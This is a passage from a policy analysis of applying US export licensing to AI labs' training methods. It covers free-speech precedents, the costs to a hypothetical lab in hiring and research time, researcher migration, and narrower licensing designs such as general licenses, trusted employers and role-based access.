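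California law leaves labs some room to investigate employees and applicants. The Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act (ICRAA) waives its advance notice and consent requirements when an employer already suspects someone of misconduct, so a lab that found a hidden recorder could hire investigators without warning its suspect. The state also restricts employers' use of credit reports but exempts jobs with access to trade secrets, which would probably let a lab check whether a researcher who knows its training methods is deep in debt. ICRAA remains an obstacle to secret assessments of people who have given no cause for suspicion, including most applicants.

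Khawam and Schnabel suggest that Congress override the procedural parts of ICRAA and similar state laws, but only for defined sensitive jobs in AI. That narrow scope is sensible, but the override wouldn't be enough to keep a background report secret. The federal Fair Credit Reporting Act requires employers to give applicants a copy of a report before rejecting them because of it, so Congress would have to change that law too.

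It would also hurt innocent people whom a vetting program flags, because someone who can't see a report can't point out that it describes a different person with the same name. A fairer exception might let an independent reviewer see the full file and hear the person's side before the lab decides.

### Is a license to explain a method a restraint on speech?

If a lab lacks the license it needs to share an export-controlled method with a foreign colleague, an American researcher there would break the law by explaining the method to her. The rule therefore restricts a citizen's speech because of the listener's nationality. A rule that requires the government's permission before someone speaks is a prior restraint, and US courts presume that such rules violate the First Amendment.

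The closest precedents come from the 1990s, when the government required licenses to export encryption software. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle and learned that he needed a license as an arms exporter. He sued, and in May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, ruled 2–1 for him in *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice*. The majority held that source code is speech because cryptographers use it to explain their ideas to each other. It found the licensing scheme unconstitutional because officials had almost unlimited discretion, there was no deadline for a decision once a case reached the President, and applicants could not effectively challenge a refusal in court.

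The ruling isn't binding because the Ninth Circuit withdrew it to rehear the case with more judges. The government relaxed its encryption rules in January 2000, before those judges decided the case. But three months later the Sixth Circuit reached a similar conclusion about source code in *Junger v. Daley*. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to put encryption programs on his website for a course on computers and the law. The court held that the First Amendment protects source code as a means of exchanging ideas about programming. It added that judges should consider what the code can do when weighing the government's interests. It sent the case back to the lower court without deciding whether the licensing rules were valid.

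#### The government's reply

In both cases, the government argued that it was regulating what encryption code does and was not trying to suppress ideas about it. People could export a printed book containing the code without a license, but they needed one to export the same code on a disk, which a computer could run almost immediately. If a court accepts that a rule is aimed at what code does, it applies a more lenient test, under which the rule must serve an important interest and must not burden much more speech than necessary.

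A training method shows how far this argument reaches. The simplest way to train a neural network, which is in every textbook, is to repeat the step

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta g_t$$

where $\theta_t$ stands for the model's weights at step $t$, $g_t$ for the direction in which the error grows fastest, and $\eta$ for the size of the step. A researcher can say this aloud ("move the weights a little way against the gradient"), write the formula on a whiteboard or type a line of Python. All three express the same idea, but only the Python makes a computer do anything.

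The government could therefore repeat its argument from the encryption cases for a secret optimizer written in Python. The argument is much weaker for the whiteboard talk, because the whole purpose of the license would be to stop Lin from learning an idea. AI coding tools complicate this distinction because they can now turn a clear spoken explanation into working code within minutes. The government could argue that this makes the explanation functional too, but that argument would be too broad, because it would also turn almost any clear set of instructions into conduct.

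The government has better precedent in cases on the arms export rules, which cover technical data shared in any form. In *United States v. Edler Industries* (1978), the Ninth Circuit accepted licensing for technical assistance to foreign companies, but only after reading the law to cover only information directly related to specific weapons. In 2012 the same court upheld the conviction of Chi Mak, a California engineer who had tried to send naval technical data to China. A training method for general-purpose models has a much looser connection to any weapon, so these cases would support a control list entry for military AI more than one for optimizers.

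In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court said that a ban on giving expert advice to terrorist groups regulated speech, not just conduct, because its application depended on what people said. The Court still upheld the ban, deferring heavily to the government on national security. A court might well find that requiring a license to explain training methods also regulates speech. It would then have to decide whether sharing them with a colleague at an American company calls for anything like the same caution as advising a terrorist organization.

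#### How strong the objection is for AI know-how

Bernstein and Junger wanted to publish, while labs want to keep their methods secret. Encryption code stayed under control even after publication, but a lab could free a training method from the EAR by publishing it. A license requirement would therefore be much less like censorship, because the lab could still publish. The awkward result is that the lab could put the method on its website without permission but would need a license to explain it privately to Lin. A court that applied a strict test might ask how a rule with such a large gap protects national security. The government could reasonably answer that labs have strong commercial reasons not to publish.

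Researchers have also promised their employer not to disclose its secrets, so their speech is already limited. But the lab wants them to have this conversation, and the government would forbid it.

The licensing process still has the faults that the *Bernstein* majority found. A decision can take much longer than the official 90 days, and the 2018 Act shields most licensing decisions from the usual court review of federal agencies. A court would probably still hear a constitutional claim. Legion's lawsuit over the June order ended too early to test any of this.

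A narrow entry for a well-defined method, with prompt decisions and a real right of appeal, would have a reasonable chance of surviving in court. An entry broad enough to cover ordinary research meetings would be much harder to defend. A confidential letter to one lab would be the most vulnerable, because officials would be choosing which topic to forbid without a public standard, and the researchers might be unable to say publicly what the government had stopped them from discussing.

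## What licensing would cost labs in hiring and research

Suppose BIS put the training methods that half of a lab's researchers use on the control list. A lab with 1,000 technical staff might then need about 60 licenses in the first year if the control covered only Country Group D:5, or 180 if it applied worldwide, like the June 2026 order. At BIS's recent processing speed, the lab would lose less than 2% of its research time to waiting. It could lose more to refusals, or to researchers leaving or never coming. These estimates depend on how many of the lab's staff are on temporary visas, which no leading lab seems to have published.

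### Who works at US labs

The familiar figure that 70% of leading US AI researchers were born or educated abroad comes from CSET's *Voices of Innovation*, which identified 217 people who ranked in the top 100 for AI papers, citations or h-index (a measure that combines the two) between 2010 and 2021. The figure describes these researchers as of September 2022, although Just Security dates it to July 2023. About 74% of them worked mainly at universities while they published those papers, and most were late in their careers or retired. China was the largest foreign source, with 50 people, followed by India with 14.

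Conference papers give a better picture of younger researchers. MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023), from a think tank that has since closed, covers authors at the December 2022 meeting of NeurIPS, one of the most selective AI conferences, and uses the country of a person's first degree as a stand-in for origin. Among the authors at US institutions, 38% had a first degree from China and 37% from the United States, according to VnExpress' *How Chinese graduates fuel US dominance in AI*. The Chinese share had been 27% in 2019. (Just Security gives 38% as the Chinese-educated share of all authors at NeurIPS 2024 and other leading conferences. In MacroPolo's original data, that wider share had already reached 47% in 2022.)

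The Economist applied the same method to 600 papers from the December 2025 conference and found that about 35% of authors at American institutions had a Chinese first degree, roughly as many as had an American one. But the leading labs publish little of their best work, so conference authors may not resemble their staff. The Economist also looked at 483 people whom OpenAI credited for its GPT-5 model and found that 15% had at least one degree from a Chinese institution. The list includes marketing and design staff, so the share among researchers is probably higher.

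Only people on temporary visas would need licenses, and none of these studies counts them. A federal table, NCSES's *Citizenship status of foreign-born STEM workers* (2026), helps set a rough upper limit. In 2023, about 48% of science and technology workers from China and about 59% of those from India were not US citizens. If 35% of a lab's researchers came from China and the same share of them were noncitizens, about 17% of the lab's researchers would be Chinese noncitizens. If 15% came from China, the figure would be about 7%. Some of these noncitizens have green cards and would need no license. But AI researchers are younger than most technology workers and have had less time to get citizenship, so a larger share of them may be noncitizens.

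Visa records are also incomplete. *Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be ‘Targeted’ Under Trump* (Rahman, 2026) reports that the government approved 219 H-1B workers for Anthropic between fiscal years 2021 and 2026. That count excludes people on O-1 visas or student work permits, but includes anyone who has since left or obtained a green card. The number is likely to grow. Business Today (2026) reports that Anthropic had 59 certified H-1B applications in the second quarter of fiscal 2026, up from 10 a year earlier, while OpenAI's rose from 20 to 63. New graduates are especially likely to need visas, since temporary visa holders earned 62% of US computer science doctorates in 2022, according to NCSES's *Share of research doctorates, by citizenship status and field of degree*.

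### An estimate for a lab of 1,000

The invented lab has 1,000 technical staff and hires 200 more during the year. The estimate also assumes that:

- 30% of current staff and new hires are on temporary visas.
- A third of those visa holders count as coming from D:5 countries, nearly all from China. China's share of the foreign-born or foreign-educated researchers in CSET's sample was about the same.
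- Half of the technical staff need the listed methods for their work, whatever their nationality.
- The lab applies on the first possible day, and BIS takes 62 days, its average for all licenses in 2025. That is about 44 working days.
- A researcher who is waiting gets half as much done as usual.
- BIS approves every application.
- A working year has 230 days.

The number of licenses is then

$$L = (S + H) \times v \times k \times e$$

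where $S$ is current staff, $H$ is new hires, $v$ is the share on temporary visas, $k$ is the share of those whose country triggers the requirement, and $e$ is the share who need the methods. For the D:5 control, $L = 1{,}200 \times 0.3 \times \tfrac{1}{3} \times 0.5 = 60$. For the worldwide control $k$ is 1, and the lab needs 180 licenses.

The researcher loses 22 days of work per license, half of the 44-day wait. The table varies the visa share and includes a case with a 180-day wait, because some companies have reported much longer waits than BIS's average.

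| Share on temporary visas | Control | Licenses | Days lost, 62-day wait | Days lost, 180-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | D:5 | 30 | 700 | 1,900 |
| 15% | Worldwide | 90 | 2,000 | 5,800 |
| 30% | D:5 | 60 | 1,300 | 3,900 |
| 30% | Worldwide | 180 | 4,000 | 11,600 |
| 45% | D:5 | 90 | 2,000 | 5,800 |
| 45% | Worldwide | 270 | 5,900 | 17,400 |

In the central case, labs lose about 4,000 days of work, or 17 person-years, to the worldwide control. That is 1.7% of a year's work for 1,000 people, a smaller loss than the labs' alarm in June might suggest. The worst case in the table is a loss of 7.6%. Paperwork adds relatively little. If each of 180 applications took 30 hours of lawyers' and managers' time, together they would occupy about three people for a year.

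The wait would probably be longer than 62 days, because the labs' own applications would lengthen the queue. BIS reviewed about 1,500 deemed export applications in 2022. Five labs of this size would add 900 under the worldwide control, most of them in the first week.

The assumption that BIS approves everyone matters even more. Suppose BIS adopted a presumption of denial for China and refused licenses to the 50 current employees from D:5 countries who use the methods. If each became permanently half as useful to the lab, the lab would lose 5,750 days of work every year. A control that covers fewer countries could therefore lose a lab more working days than a worldwide one, if BIS refuses most applications under the narrower control and grants nearly all under the worldwide one.

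### Meetings, code and logs

The estimate counts only the time of people who are waiting, but their colleagues would lose time as well. On the first day of the control, nobody on the invented lab's staff has a license yet. If eight people who use a listed method meet, and the group is a random mix, the chance that at least one of them needs a license is

$$1 - 0.9^8 \approx 57\%$$

under the D:5 control and $1 - 0.7^8 \approx 94\%$ under the worldwide one. The speaker would have to avoid the method or ask someone to leave the room. Teams could regroup so that the unlicensed people worked together on something else, but then the lab would be choosing its teams by passport.

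This would ease once BIS had approved the first batch. With 30 new hires a year needing licenses and a 62-day wait, only about five people would be waiting at any time, even under the worldwide control. Differences between licenses would last longer. One researcher's license might cover a listed optimizer but not the data recipe, and a colleague's might cover both methods but only for one project. Someone would have to keep a record of what each license covered and update it whenever a project changed direction.

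Code would be harder to divide than meetings. If the listed optimizer is part of the shared training code, the lab would have to move it into a restricted repository and give everyone else a compiled version or an older substitute. An unlicensed researcher could run experiments with the compiled version but couldn't read its source code to trace a bug. With the substitute, the results may not carry over to the lab's main model. The lab would also need a restricted chat channel for the method, so unlicensed newcomers would miss the discussions of odd results and failed runs that they'd normally learn from. Labs also use AI agents to write much of their code, and each agent would need the same permissions as the researcher it works for.

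Logs of which files staff open and what they ask internal models are easier to add. A lab worried about theft would want them anyway, so not all of them count as a burden of licensing. The added burden comes when a researcher's citizenship forces the lab to exclude her from work on a problem she understands best.

### Offices in London and Zurich

Several leading labs have research staff in London or Zurich. Sending a listed method from San Francisco to London is an ordinary export to the United Kingdom, even if the person who opens the file is American. Under a worldwide control, the London office would need a license before anyone there could work on the method.

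Under a D:5 control, the London office could receive the method without a license, but it would still have to check its own staff. If a Chinese citizen in London reads the file, the EAR count this as a deemed reexport, a release outside the United States to someone from a third country, and the release requires a license for China. The test of most recent citizenship or permanent residency also applies. Section 734.20 of the EAR waives the license requirement for some permanent employees of an office that already has authorization.

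If the Zurich team invents a method without using controlled US technology, the EAR generally do not apply to it until it enters the United States, for example when the team sends it to San Francisco. Lin, the hypothetical Chinese researcher from the earlier sections, could therefore work on such a method in Zurich without a license, but she would need one to learn a listed method from San Francisco.

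A lab could use this to keep its foreign researchers productive, but only by separating them from their American colleagues, which few labs would want to do for one method. If a lab expected a broad control to last for years, though, it might start whole projects abroad, and the United States would then have less control over the results than it does now.

### Publishing to escape the rule

A lab can end the control on a method by publishing it, so licensing makes secrecy more expensive. If a person-year costs the hypothetical lab $1 million, the worldwide control costs it about $17 million in the first year. A secret method that cuts the cost of a $500 million training run by a fifth saves $100 million per run, and publishing it would give every rival the same saving, so the lab would keep it secret and apply for the licenses. The lab might publish a method that saves only 2%, or $10 million,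 if no other listed method remained. But if BIS had listed a dozen methods, the same researchers would still need licenses for the other eleven, so publishing one would save very little.

Labs can also avoid licensing through the exclusion for fundamental research. If a lab promises a team from the start that it can publish its results, the work can fall outside the EAR, and Lin could join the team on her first day. The lab might split into an open group that hires from anywhere and a closed group made up mostly of citizens and green card holders. This arrangement could suit work the lab doesn't mind sharing, such as some safety research, but it would cut the open group off from the lab's best methods.

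Licensing could also make labs more secretive. When a team hasn't decided whether to publish, the lab's lawyers would probably tell it to treat the work as controlled, which means discussing it with fewer people and giving fewer talks. Researchers at rival labs would hear less about each other's work, including work that later proved publishable. The trend toward secrecy doesn't depend on a license rule. The Economist notes that leading American researchers increasingly work in secretive labs, while China's open-source culture may encourage its researchers to publish.

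Labs would most likely publish a few minor methods sooner and guard the valuable ones more closely. A government that mainly wants to protect the valuable methods might accept that. It would have more reason to worry about a lab that had fallen behind, which might publish a major method because it had less of a lead to protect.

### Would researchers leave?

The June 2026 order applied only to Anthropic but alarmed its competitors. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told staff that weekend that the company had argued forcefully to the government that staying ahead in AI depends on hiring the best people from anywhere. The Information reported his message, which The State of AI's *The AI Industry's Worst Fear Just Came True at Anthropic* (2026) summarizes. A license would make foreigners' work on frontier models legal, so *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos*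 (Albergotti, 2026) goes too far in suggesting that, if every lab faced the same restrictions, developing these models might become illegal because so many foreigners work on them. Rozenshtein expected that a lasting control would make it very difficult for US labs to recruit abroad.

These were predictions, and OpenAI had an interest in the outcome. The order lasted eighteen days, and there seem to be no figures on researchers who quit or turned down a job because of it. Anthropic later told investors that immigration policy could make it harder to recruit (Quiroz-Gutierrez 2026, *Trump's immigration policy is so harmful to talent that Anthropic mentioned it*). But this is also weak evidence, because companies list almost every conceivable risk in investor filings.

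The visa applications are better evidence of how much labs value foreign staff. They rose sharply even though the administration introduced a $100,000 fee for certain H-1B petitions in September 2025. The fee covered only some petitions, and a judge struck it down the following June. Still, a company that applies for more visas despite such a fee is unlikely to stop hiring foreign staff because of export license paperwork.

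The researcher takes a bigger risk than the lab. A visa holder who loses a job in the United States currently has a 60-day grace period, and Rahman reports that the administration has proposed ending it. If BIS refused Lin's license and the lab had no other work for her, she could have to leave the country quickly. That risk might lead her to prefer an employer in London or Beijing.

#### After the China Initiative

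The China Initiative is the closest precedent for a policy that singled out Chinese-born researchers. The Justice Department ran it from 2018 to 2022 to prosecute economic espionage and related crimes. Many of its cases against academics concerned undisclosed ties to China, and several collapsed. *Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie et al., 2023) tracked where researchers worked through the affiliations on their papers, and found a steady increase in Chinese-origin scientists moving from the United States to China. In its survey of 1,304 such scientists in tenured or tenure-track jobs at US universities, about six in ten had thought about leaving.

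It is hard to say how much of this the prosecutions caused, because Chinese universities were improving at the same time and the pandemic disrupted travel. Researchers who consider leaving also may not leave. Licensing would presumably have a smaller effect, since a license application is far less frightening than a prosecution. But both give researchers the impression that the government distrusts them because of where they come from.

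Most established Chinese-origin AI researchers have stayed in the United States. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) tracked 100 Chinese-origin researchers who had papers at NeurIPS in 2019 and worked at US institutions. Six years later, 87 were still at US institutions, 10 had gone to Chinese ones and 3 were elsewhere. The period included most of the China Initiative, so this is good evidence that established researchers will tolerate considerable pressure before leaving. The sample is small, though, and the few who leave can matter a lot. Yang Zhilin, one of the ten who went to Chinese institutions, founded Moonshot, whose Kimi models are among the strongest open ones.

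The United States seems to be keeping most of the researchers it has while attracting a smaller share of those starting their careers. The Economist found that the share of NeurIPS authors with Chinese first degrees who worked in China rose from about a third in 2019 to 68% in 2025. Among Chinese authors with graduate degrees from abroad, the share who had returned rose from 12% to 28%. This is compatible with Sheehan and Zhuang's result because they followed people already settled in the United States, while The Economist compared new groups of authors each time.

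Better opportunities in China explain much of that change, but US policy matters at the margin. In a CSET survey that IFP cites, a third of AI PhDs who had left the United States called immigration constraints highly relevant to their decision. Limits on access may matter as well. KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics* describes a Chinese student at Princeton who had heard a rumor that researchers at US companies' Beijing offices couldn't use the same cloud services as colleagues in the United States. If that was true, the student said, it made more sense to join a Chinese company right away. This is one person reacting to a rumor, but a license requirement would create the same kind of doubt about jobs in San Francisco.

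Licensing might affect ordinary engineers more than top researchers. In *The new frontier in the US-China AI race* (2026), Li, a researcher at RSIS, an international studies school in Singapore, argues that elite researchers may still find ways to move between countries while students and mid-career engineers become less mobile. "What stops moving is the tacit layer," Li said, meaning the unwritten knowledge that people carry with them. That would partly serve the goal of keeping AI know-how out of China, but the United States would also lose what those people would have brought.

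Researchers from other countries would probably not go to China. Beijing has introduced a visa for scientists and offers generous grants, but it has had trouble recruiting foreign AI researchers, according to The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026). Under a worldwide control, a French or Indian researcher would be more likely to go to a lab in Europe or Canada.

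Even a few departures would add a lot to the working time a lab loses to licensing. Suppose 5% of the hypothetical lab's 300 visa holders left, though nobody knows whether that rate is realistic. If the lab couldn't replace them for a year, it would lose 15 person-years, nearly as much as it would lose to all the waiting under the worldwide control.

### What a leak would cost

Supporters of licensing can reply that a narrow control would spare most staff. According to Just Security, labs with good control plans could confine the burden to a small set of roles. If only 5% of the invented lab's technical staff needed the listed methods, the lab would need 18 licenses in the first year under the worldwide control and 6 under the D:5 control. With a 62-day wait, it would lose about 400 days under the worldwide control or 130 under the D:5 control, which any large lab could absorb.

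The reply works if only a few people have the most valuable know-how. For example, only one small team might know how to prepare a certain kind of data. If a lab's lead instead consists of dozens of improvements that most researchers use, licensing 5% of the staff would leave most of that lead uncontrolled.

Supporters can also point out that leaked know-how could do much more harm than the loss of 17 person-years. If methods improve sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimate, a leak that gave a rival three months' worth of progress would be like multiplying its computing power by $6^{1/4} \approx 1.57$. A Chinese developer with 100,000 chips could then do what previously took 157,000.

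If a lab's progress slows in proportion to the research time it loses, the worldwide control sets the hypothetical lab back by 1.7% of a year, or about six days. This probably overstates the delay, because progress also depends on computing power. A leak of three months' progress would shorten the lab's lead by about 91 days. To make up for the delay it causes, licensing would have to reduce the yearly chance of such a leak by about seven percentage points ($6.3 / 91 \approx 7\%$). For the D:5 control, the figure is a little over two points, provided BIS approves the applications.

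If the lab faces a 20% chance of a major leak each year, and foreign persons are twice as likely to leak as other staff, they account for about nine of the 20 points. To achieve the required seven-point reduction, worldwide licensing would have to prevent about three-quarters of those leaks, which is hard to believe of a system that has refused fewer than 1% of applications. If 5% of the visa holders also left, the required reduction would exceed nine points, and licensing would do more harm than good even if it stopped every leak by a foreign person.

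Licensing is easier to justify for more valuable secrets. If a leak gave a rival a full year's progress, worldwide licensing would have to prevent only about one in five leaks by foreign persons to break even, assuming nobody left because of it. That is still demanding but no longer absurd, and the D:5 control would have to prevent a smaller share. The calculation also counts only the lab's own lead, whereas a government might care more about military uses of what leaks.

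Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, who co-wrote the study of the 100 researchers, thinks the balance clearly favors openness. He told Nikkei Asia that Chinese researchers do a quarter to a third of US AI research, and that it is very difficult to imagine enough theft to match that contribution. He is probably right about the total, but a license requirement wouldn't remove all of those researchers, so the relevant comparison is between the people it would drive away and the leaks it would prevent.

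China also depends less on either group than it once did. The Hoover Institution (2026) studied the 356 researchers credited on DeepSeek's seven foundational papers and found that more than half had never had an affiliation outside China. Most of those who had trained in the United States had returned to China, though a sample of DeepSeek researchers leaves out people who stayed in America for good. *US chases AI talent abroad as China strengthens its homegrown pipeline* (Hsiao, 2026) reports the study's argument that visa curbs and export controls alone can no longer close the talent gap. If Chinese labs can find many of the same methods themselves, a leak saves them less time, and licensing has to prevent more leaks to justify the harm to hiring and research.

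## Narrower ways to license access

BIS could control a training method without licensing every foreign researcher who uses it. It could let existing staff keep using the method but ask for reports, approve the employer instead of each employee, confine the method to a few roles, or exempt citizens of friendly countries. All of these would reduce the number of licenses. Chinese citizens are the hard cases, because BIS would have to either give them access with little review or mostly deny it.

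The designs are easier to compare using a hypothetical US lab where 40 people know a secret training method. Twenty-eight are US citizens, green card holders or otherwise exempt from deemed export licensing. The other 12 are on visas: five are Chinese citizens, four are Indian, and three are British or French. One of the Chinese researchers used to work for a company on the Entity List. If BIS listed the method and required a license for every country, the lab would need 12 licenses.

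### A general license for existing staff

A general license is a standing permission in the regulations that anyone who meets its terms can use without applying. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) created two for foreign employees in September 2024, when it put new controls on quantum computing, advanced chips and metal 3D printing. Its *Commerce Control List Additions and Revisions* (2024) limited the deemed export requirement for these technologies to people from D:5 countries and from a second group, D:1, for countries that raise national security concerns. China and Russia are in both groups. An Indian or French engineer needs no license under these controls.

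BIS then treated Chinese employees differently in each field:

| Field | On staff on September 6, 2024 | Hired later |
|---|---|---|
| Quantum computing | No individual license | No individual license |
| Gate-all-around chips, a design for the most advanced processors | No individual license | License |
| Metal 3D printing | No license for those who already had access | License |

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 736* gives the exact terms. The chip license covers employees and contractors who already worked for a company on the day the rule took effect, and it also covers later versions of the same technology. Neither general license covers anyone on the Entity List or the government's other lists of restricted parties.

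BIS was most lenient with quantum computing because the field depends heavily on foreign nationals. It noted that more than half of quantum-related degrees in the United States go to temporary residents, and that ordinary licensing would be "devastating to the continued progress of future developments" in the field. It had no comparable information for metal 3D printing, so it required licenses for new staff. AI labs that want the same terms as quantum computing will probably have to tell BIS how many of their researchers are on visas and where those researchers come from.

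Employers that use the general licenses must file reports with the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). For quantum technology, they must submit the same information about each person that a license application would contain, by February 1 for the previous calendar year, according to the eCFR's *Reporting on quantum deemed exports and deemed reexports*. When someone leaves, the employer has 30 days to report it and to say, if it knows, whether the person is going to a job in a D:1 or D:5 country. The chip reports require less detail. Under BIS's *Reporting on GAAFET General License*, the annual report must describe the technology, the parties involved and the end product, but employers don't have to submit anyone's resume.

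If an employee's access to quantum technology looks inconsistent with national security, BIS can require a license for that access to continue. But a researcher who starts in the first week of January might not appear in a report to BIS until almost 13 months later.

#### What the 2024 licenses achieved

There is little public evidence on whether the quantum reporting rule has caught any problems. Zhang (2024) interviewed Kevin Wolf, a former senior BIS official, for *US Puts Export Controls on Quantum Computers*. Wolf thought BIS was keeping the status quo while it collected information, so that it could decide in a year or so whether to change it. The rule was still in force in June 2026, after more than 20 months. BIS doesn't seem to have published how many people employers have reported, or whether it has ever stopped anyone's access.

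The reporting burden is easier to see. Carl Williams, a quantum consultant, told Zhang that large companies already had the staff to handle the reports, while small ones would have to hire lawyers and keep up with the requirements. A leading AI lab could easily manage a yearly report on a few dozen people, but a startup with eight employees might decide that hiring a Chinese researcher wasn't worth the trouble.

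Under the chip terms, nobody on the invented team would need a license at first. This makes sense because all 12 visa holders already know the method, and stopping their access would protect only later improvements. But turnover would create a problem, because a sixth Chinese researcher would need a license, and BIS would presume denial if it copied the rest of the 2024 rule. After several years, the team might have no Chinese members, even though BIS had never refused any of the original five.

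The chip license might also tie people to their employers, since its wording is unclear about whether an engineer who changes companies keeps the permission. AI researchers often move between labs. If Chinese researchers lost access by moving, they would have much less bargaining power than their colleagues, and a lab might have less reason to treat them well.

### Approving the employer

The idea of approving companies goes back to the Deemed Export Advisory Committee, which Commerce convened after the dispute over country of birth. The committee reported in *The Deemed Export Rule in the Era of Globalization* (2007) that three companies had filed 54% of recently processed deemed export applications. Reviewing the same few employers' paperwork hundreds of times is a poor use of officials' attention, so the committee proposed a class of "Trusted Entities", companies and universities that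 could decide for themselves whether to give an employee access.

An employer would need a good compliance record and a training program to qualify. It would handle its own licensing questions, regularly send the government lists of who had received controlled information, report violations immediately, and undergo a yearly audit. People and knowledge could then move freely within the organization, including its foreign subsidiaries.

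This was less generous than it sounds because officials would consider trusted status only at the sixth step of a seven-step test. They would first assess the person's probable loyalty, based on citizenship, birthplace, past residence and past activities. The applicant could normally assume approval after 30 days without an answer. Officials would then refuse access if the information was classified or if its military use was "truly significant". Information available abroad and fundamental research would need no license, so trusted status would matter only for the remaining information.

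For a general-purpose training method, the decision would depend almost entirely on the step about military use. If officials judged the method truly significant, they would refuse all 12 visa holders, including the British and French ones, however well the lab guarded its secrets. If they judged it insignificant, a trusted lab could clear all 12 itself, subject to the loyalty check. The panel had in mind things like stealth and nuclear technology, whose military significance is usually obvious. A better training method could help a military a great deal or very little, depending on what someone trains with it.

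The trade association NFTC (2008) and eleven other business groups had doubts too, and wrote to the commerce secretary in February 2008 to question whether the panel's recommendations were practical.

#### The 2008 exception that BIS never adopted

That October, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed a version of the idea in its *Export Administration Regulations* (2008). The exception, called "intra-company transfer", would have let an approved parent company and the companies it controlled share many listed items for internal use without individual licenses. It would also have covered their foreign employees.

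A company would have to submit a control plan with the usual elements and a few more. Foreign employees would sign nondisclosure agreements that lasted as long as the technology remained export-controlled, even if they left the company. The company would check these employees against government lists, and each year it would give BIS the name, nationality and date of birth of everyone who had received technology under the exception. BIS planned to audit each company about every two years.

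The exception excluded nationals of North Korea and of Country Group E, which covers embargoed and terrorism-supporting countries. It didn't exclude Chinese nationals, but a company couldn't use it for anyone whose current or former employer was on a government list of concern. This was stricter than the ordinary deemed export rule, under which resigning from a listed organization ends the extra requirement.

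BIS never put the exception into force, and it doesn't seem to have published an explanation. Manufacturers had wanted something like it for years. IndustryWeek's *NAM Supports Modernized Export Controls* (2008) reports that the National Association of Manufacturers called such an exception its top priority for dual-use controls. But the proposal changed while other departments reviewed it, and most exporters disliked the result, according to Baker Donelson's *Year End Review of Export Control Issues*. Export Law Blog's *Don’t Forget Liechtenstein!* (2008) complained of 23 pages of complex eligibility requirements.

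BIS's own estimates help explain the lukewarm support. It put the paperwork for one license at 70 minutes. Over three years, a company that already had a control plan would spend 34.8 hours getting and keeping the new authorization, and a company without one would spend 280.8 hours. The number of licenses at which the exception starts to save time is then

$$\frac{34.8 \times 60}{70} \approx 30 \quad \text{or} \quad \frac{280.8 \times 60}{70} \approx 241.$$

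Only two companies filed enough applications to pass the higher threshold, and sixteen passed or came close to the lower one. BIS expected the exception to eliminate 582 applications a year, but it would have helped very few companies. The Obama administration then began a comprehensive review of export controls in August 2009, according to the Congressional Research Service (2018). The most likely explanation is that the new administration had little reason to rescue a complicated proposal with few satisfied supporters.

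AI labs would have more to gain. Under the earlier estimate's assumptions, a lab of 1,000 technical staff would need 60 licenses in the first year, twice the lower threshold, even if the control covered only arms-embargoed countries. BIS's calculation also counted only form-filling, not the wait for a decision, which is a much greater burden on a lab.

Under the 2008 terms, only the Chinese researcher who had worked for the listed company, out of the hypothetical team's 12 visa holders, would need an individual license. This would use reviewers' time better than 12 applications would, because BIS would be reviewing the person with the most relevant history.

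The weakness is that the exception would have relied on the employer to judge everyone else, but required it to screen personnel only against lists. A researcher under pressure from a foreign government would pass if neither they nor their employers were on a list. BIS could fix some of this by requiring a proper vetting program as a condition of approval and having the lab apply it to all 40 people. The audits could then check the lab's vetting, which would be more useful than checking only whether it had kept its forms.

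#### Trusted partners in 2026

The June 26 letter on Mythos 5 was also a form of employer approval, since it exempted trusted partners and their foreign employees. Mayer Brown reports that the government approved US organizations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. The same day, another AI developer released new models to a small group of partners, having told the government which partners were taking part.

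In the published accounts, the exemption doesn't distinguish between nationalities, so a Chinese citizen at a trusted partner seems to have had the same access as a Canadian. This was generous, since an order two weeks earlier had shut out every foreign person. But there appear to have been no published criteria for becoming a trusted partner. A company could work out how to qualify from the 2008 proposal, whereas in 2026 it had to be on good terms with Commerce. There is also no record of whether the partners handled their access well, because the controls ended four days later.

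If BIS used this approach for training methods, it would need public approval criteria. Otherwise the largest labs would probably get approval first, and a lab that had quarreled with the government might never get it.

### Control by role

A lab can also reduce the number of licenses it needs by letting fewer people see the method. BIS would list a few techniques or systems, and the lab's technology control plan would set out which jobs need which parts. Only foreign persons in those jobs would need licenses.

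The 2007 panel argued for strict controls on a few technologies ("high walls" around "small fields") rather than weak controls on many. It wanted outside experts to review the control list every year, and anyone who wanted to add or keep an item would have to justify it. An annual review would suit AI methods because rivals may soon discover or publish them. Khawam and Schnabel also want to limit licensing to a few roles. They argue in Just Security that the government should publish a clear framework so that labs don't have to guess the rules from letters to individual companies.

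Keeping a list short is difficult. The panel recounts that when companies demanded a shorter control list, the government asked them to propose one. Their combined suggestions ran to more than 600 pages because each company insisted its own technology was critical. AI labs might instead want their methods left off, since a listing would mean more paperwork and slower hiring. Someone outside the labs would therefore have to decide which methods belong on the list, and would need to see the labs' secrets to do so.

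Suppose the invented lab decides that 15 of the 40 people need the full method to do their jobs. Four of the 15 are on visas, and two of those four are Chinese. The other 25 only need to run it, so the lab gives them later versions in compiled form and stops showing them the source code. Under a worldwide requirement, the lab then needs four licenses instead of 12.

Unlike the other designs, this one reduces the number of people who could leak the next version, whatever their nationality. Of the 25 people who lose access to later versions, 17 are citizens or otherwise exempt from licensing.

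The split can't protect the current version, which all 40 people already know. It would also weaken over time. People outside the small group would ask why an experiment failed, and the easiest way to help them would be to explain the method. If the method worked well, the lab would want to use it in more projects, and more people would need to understand it. A control plan has to make someone responsible for approving each new person, or the group will grow from 15 back to 40 within a year.

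### Exempting citizens of allied countries

BIS could also exempt researchers whose home governments it trusts. It could do this in two quite different ways, as the case of the four Indian researchers shows.

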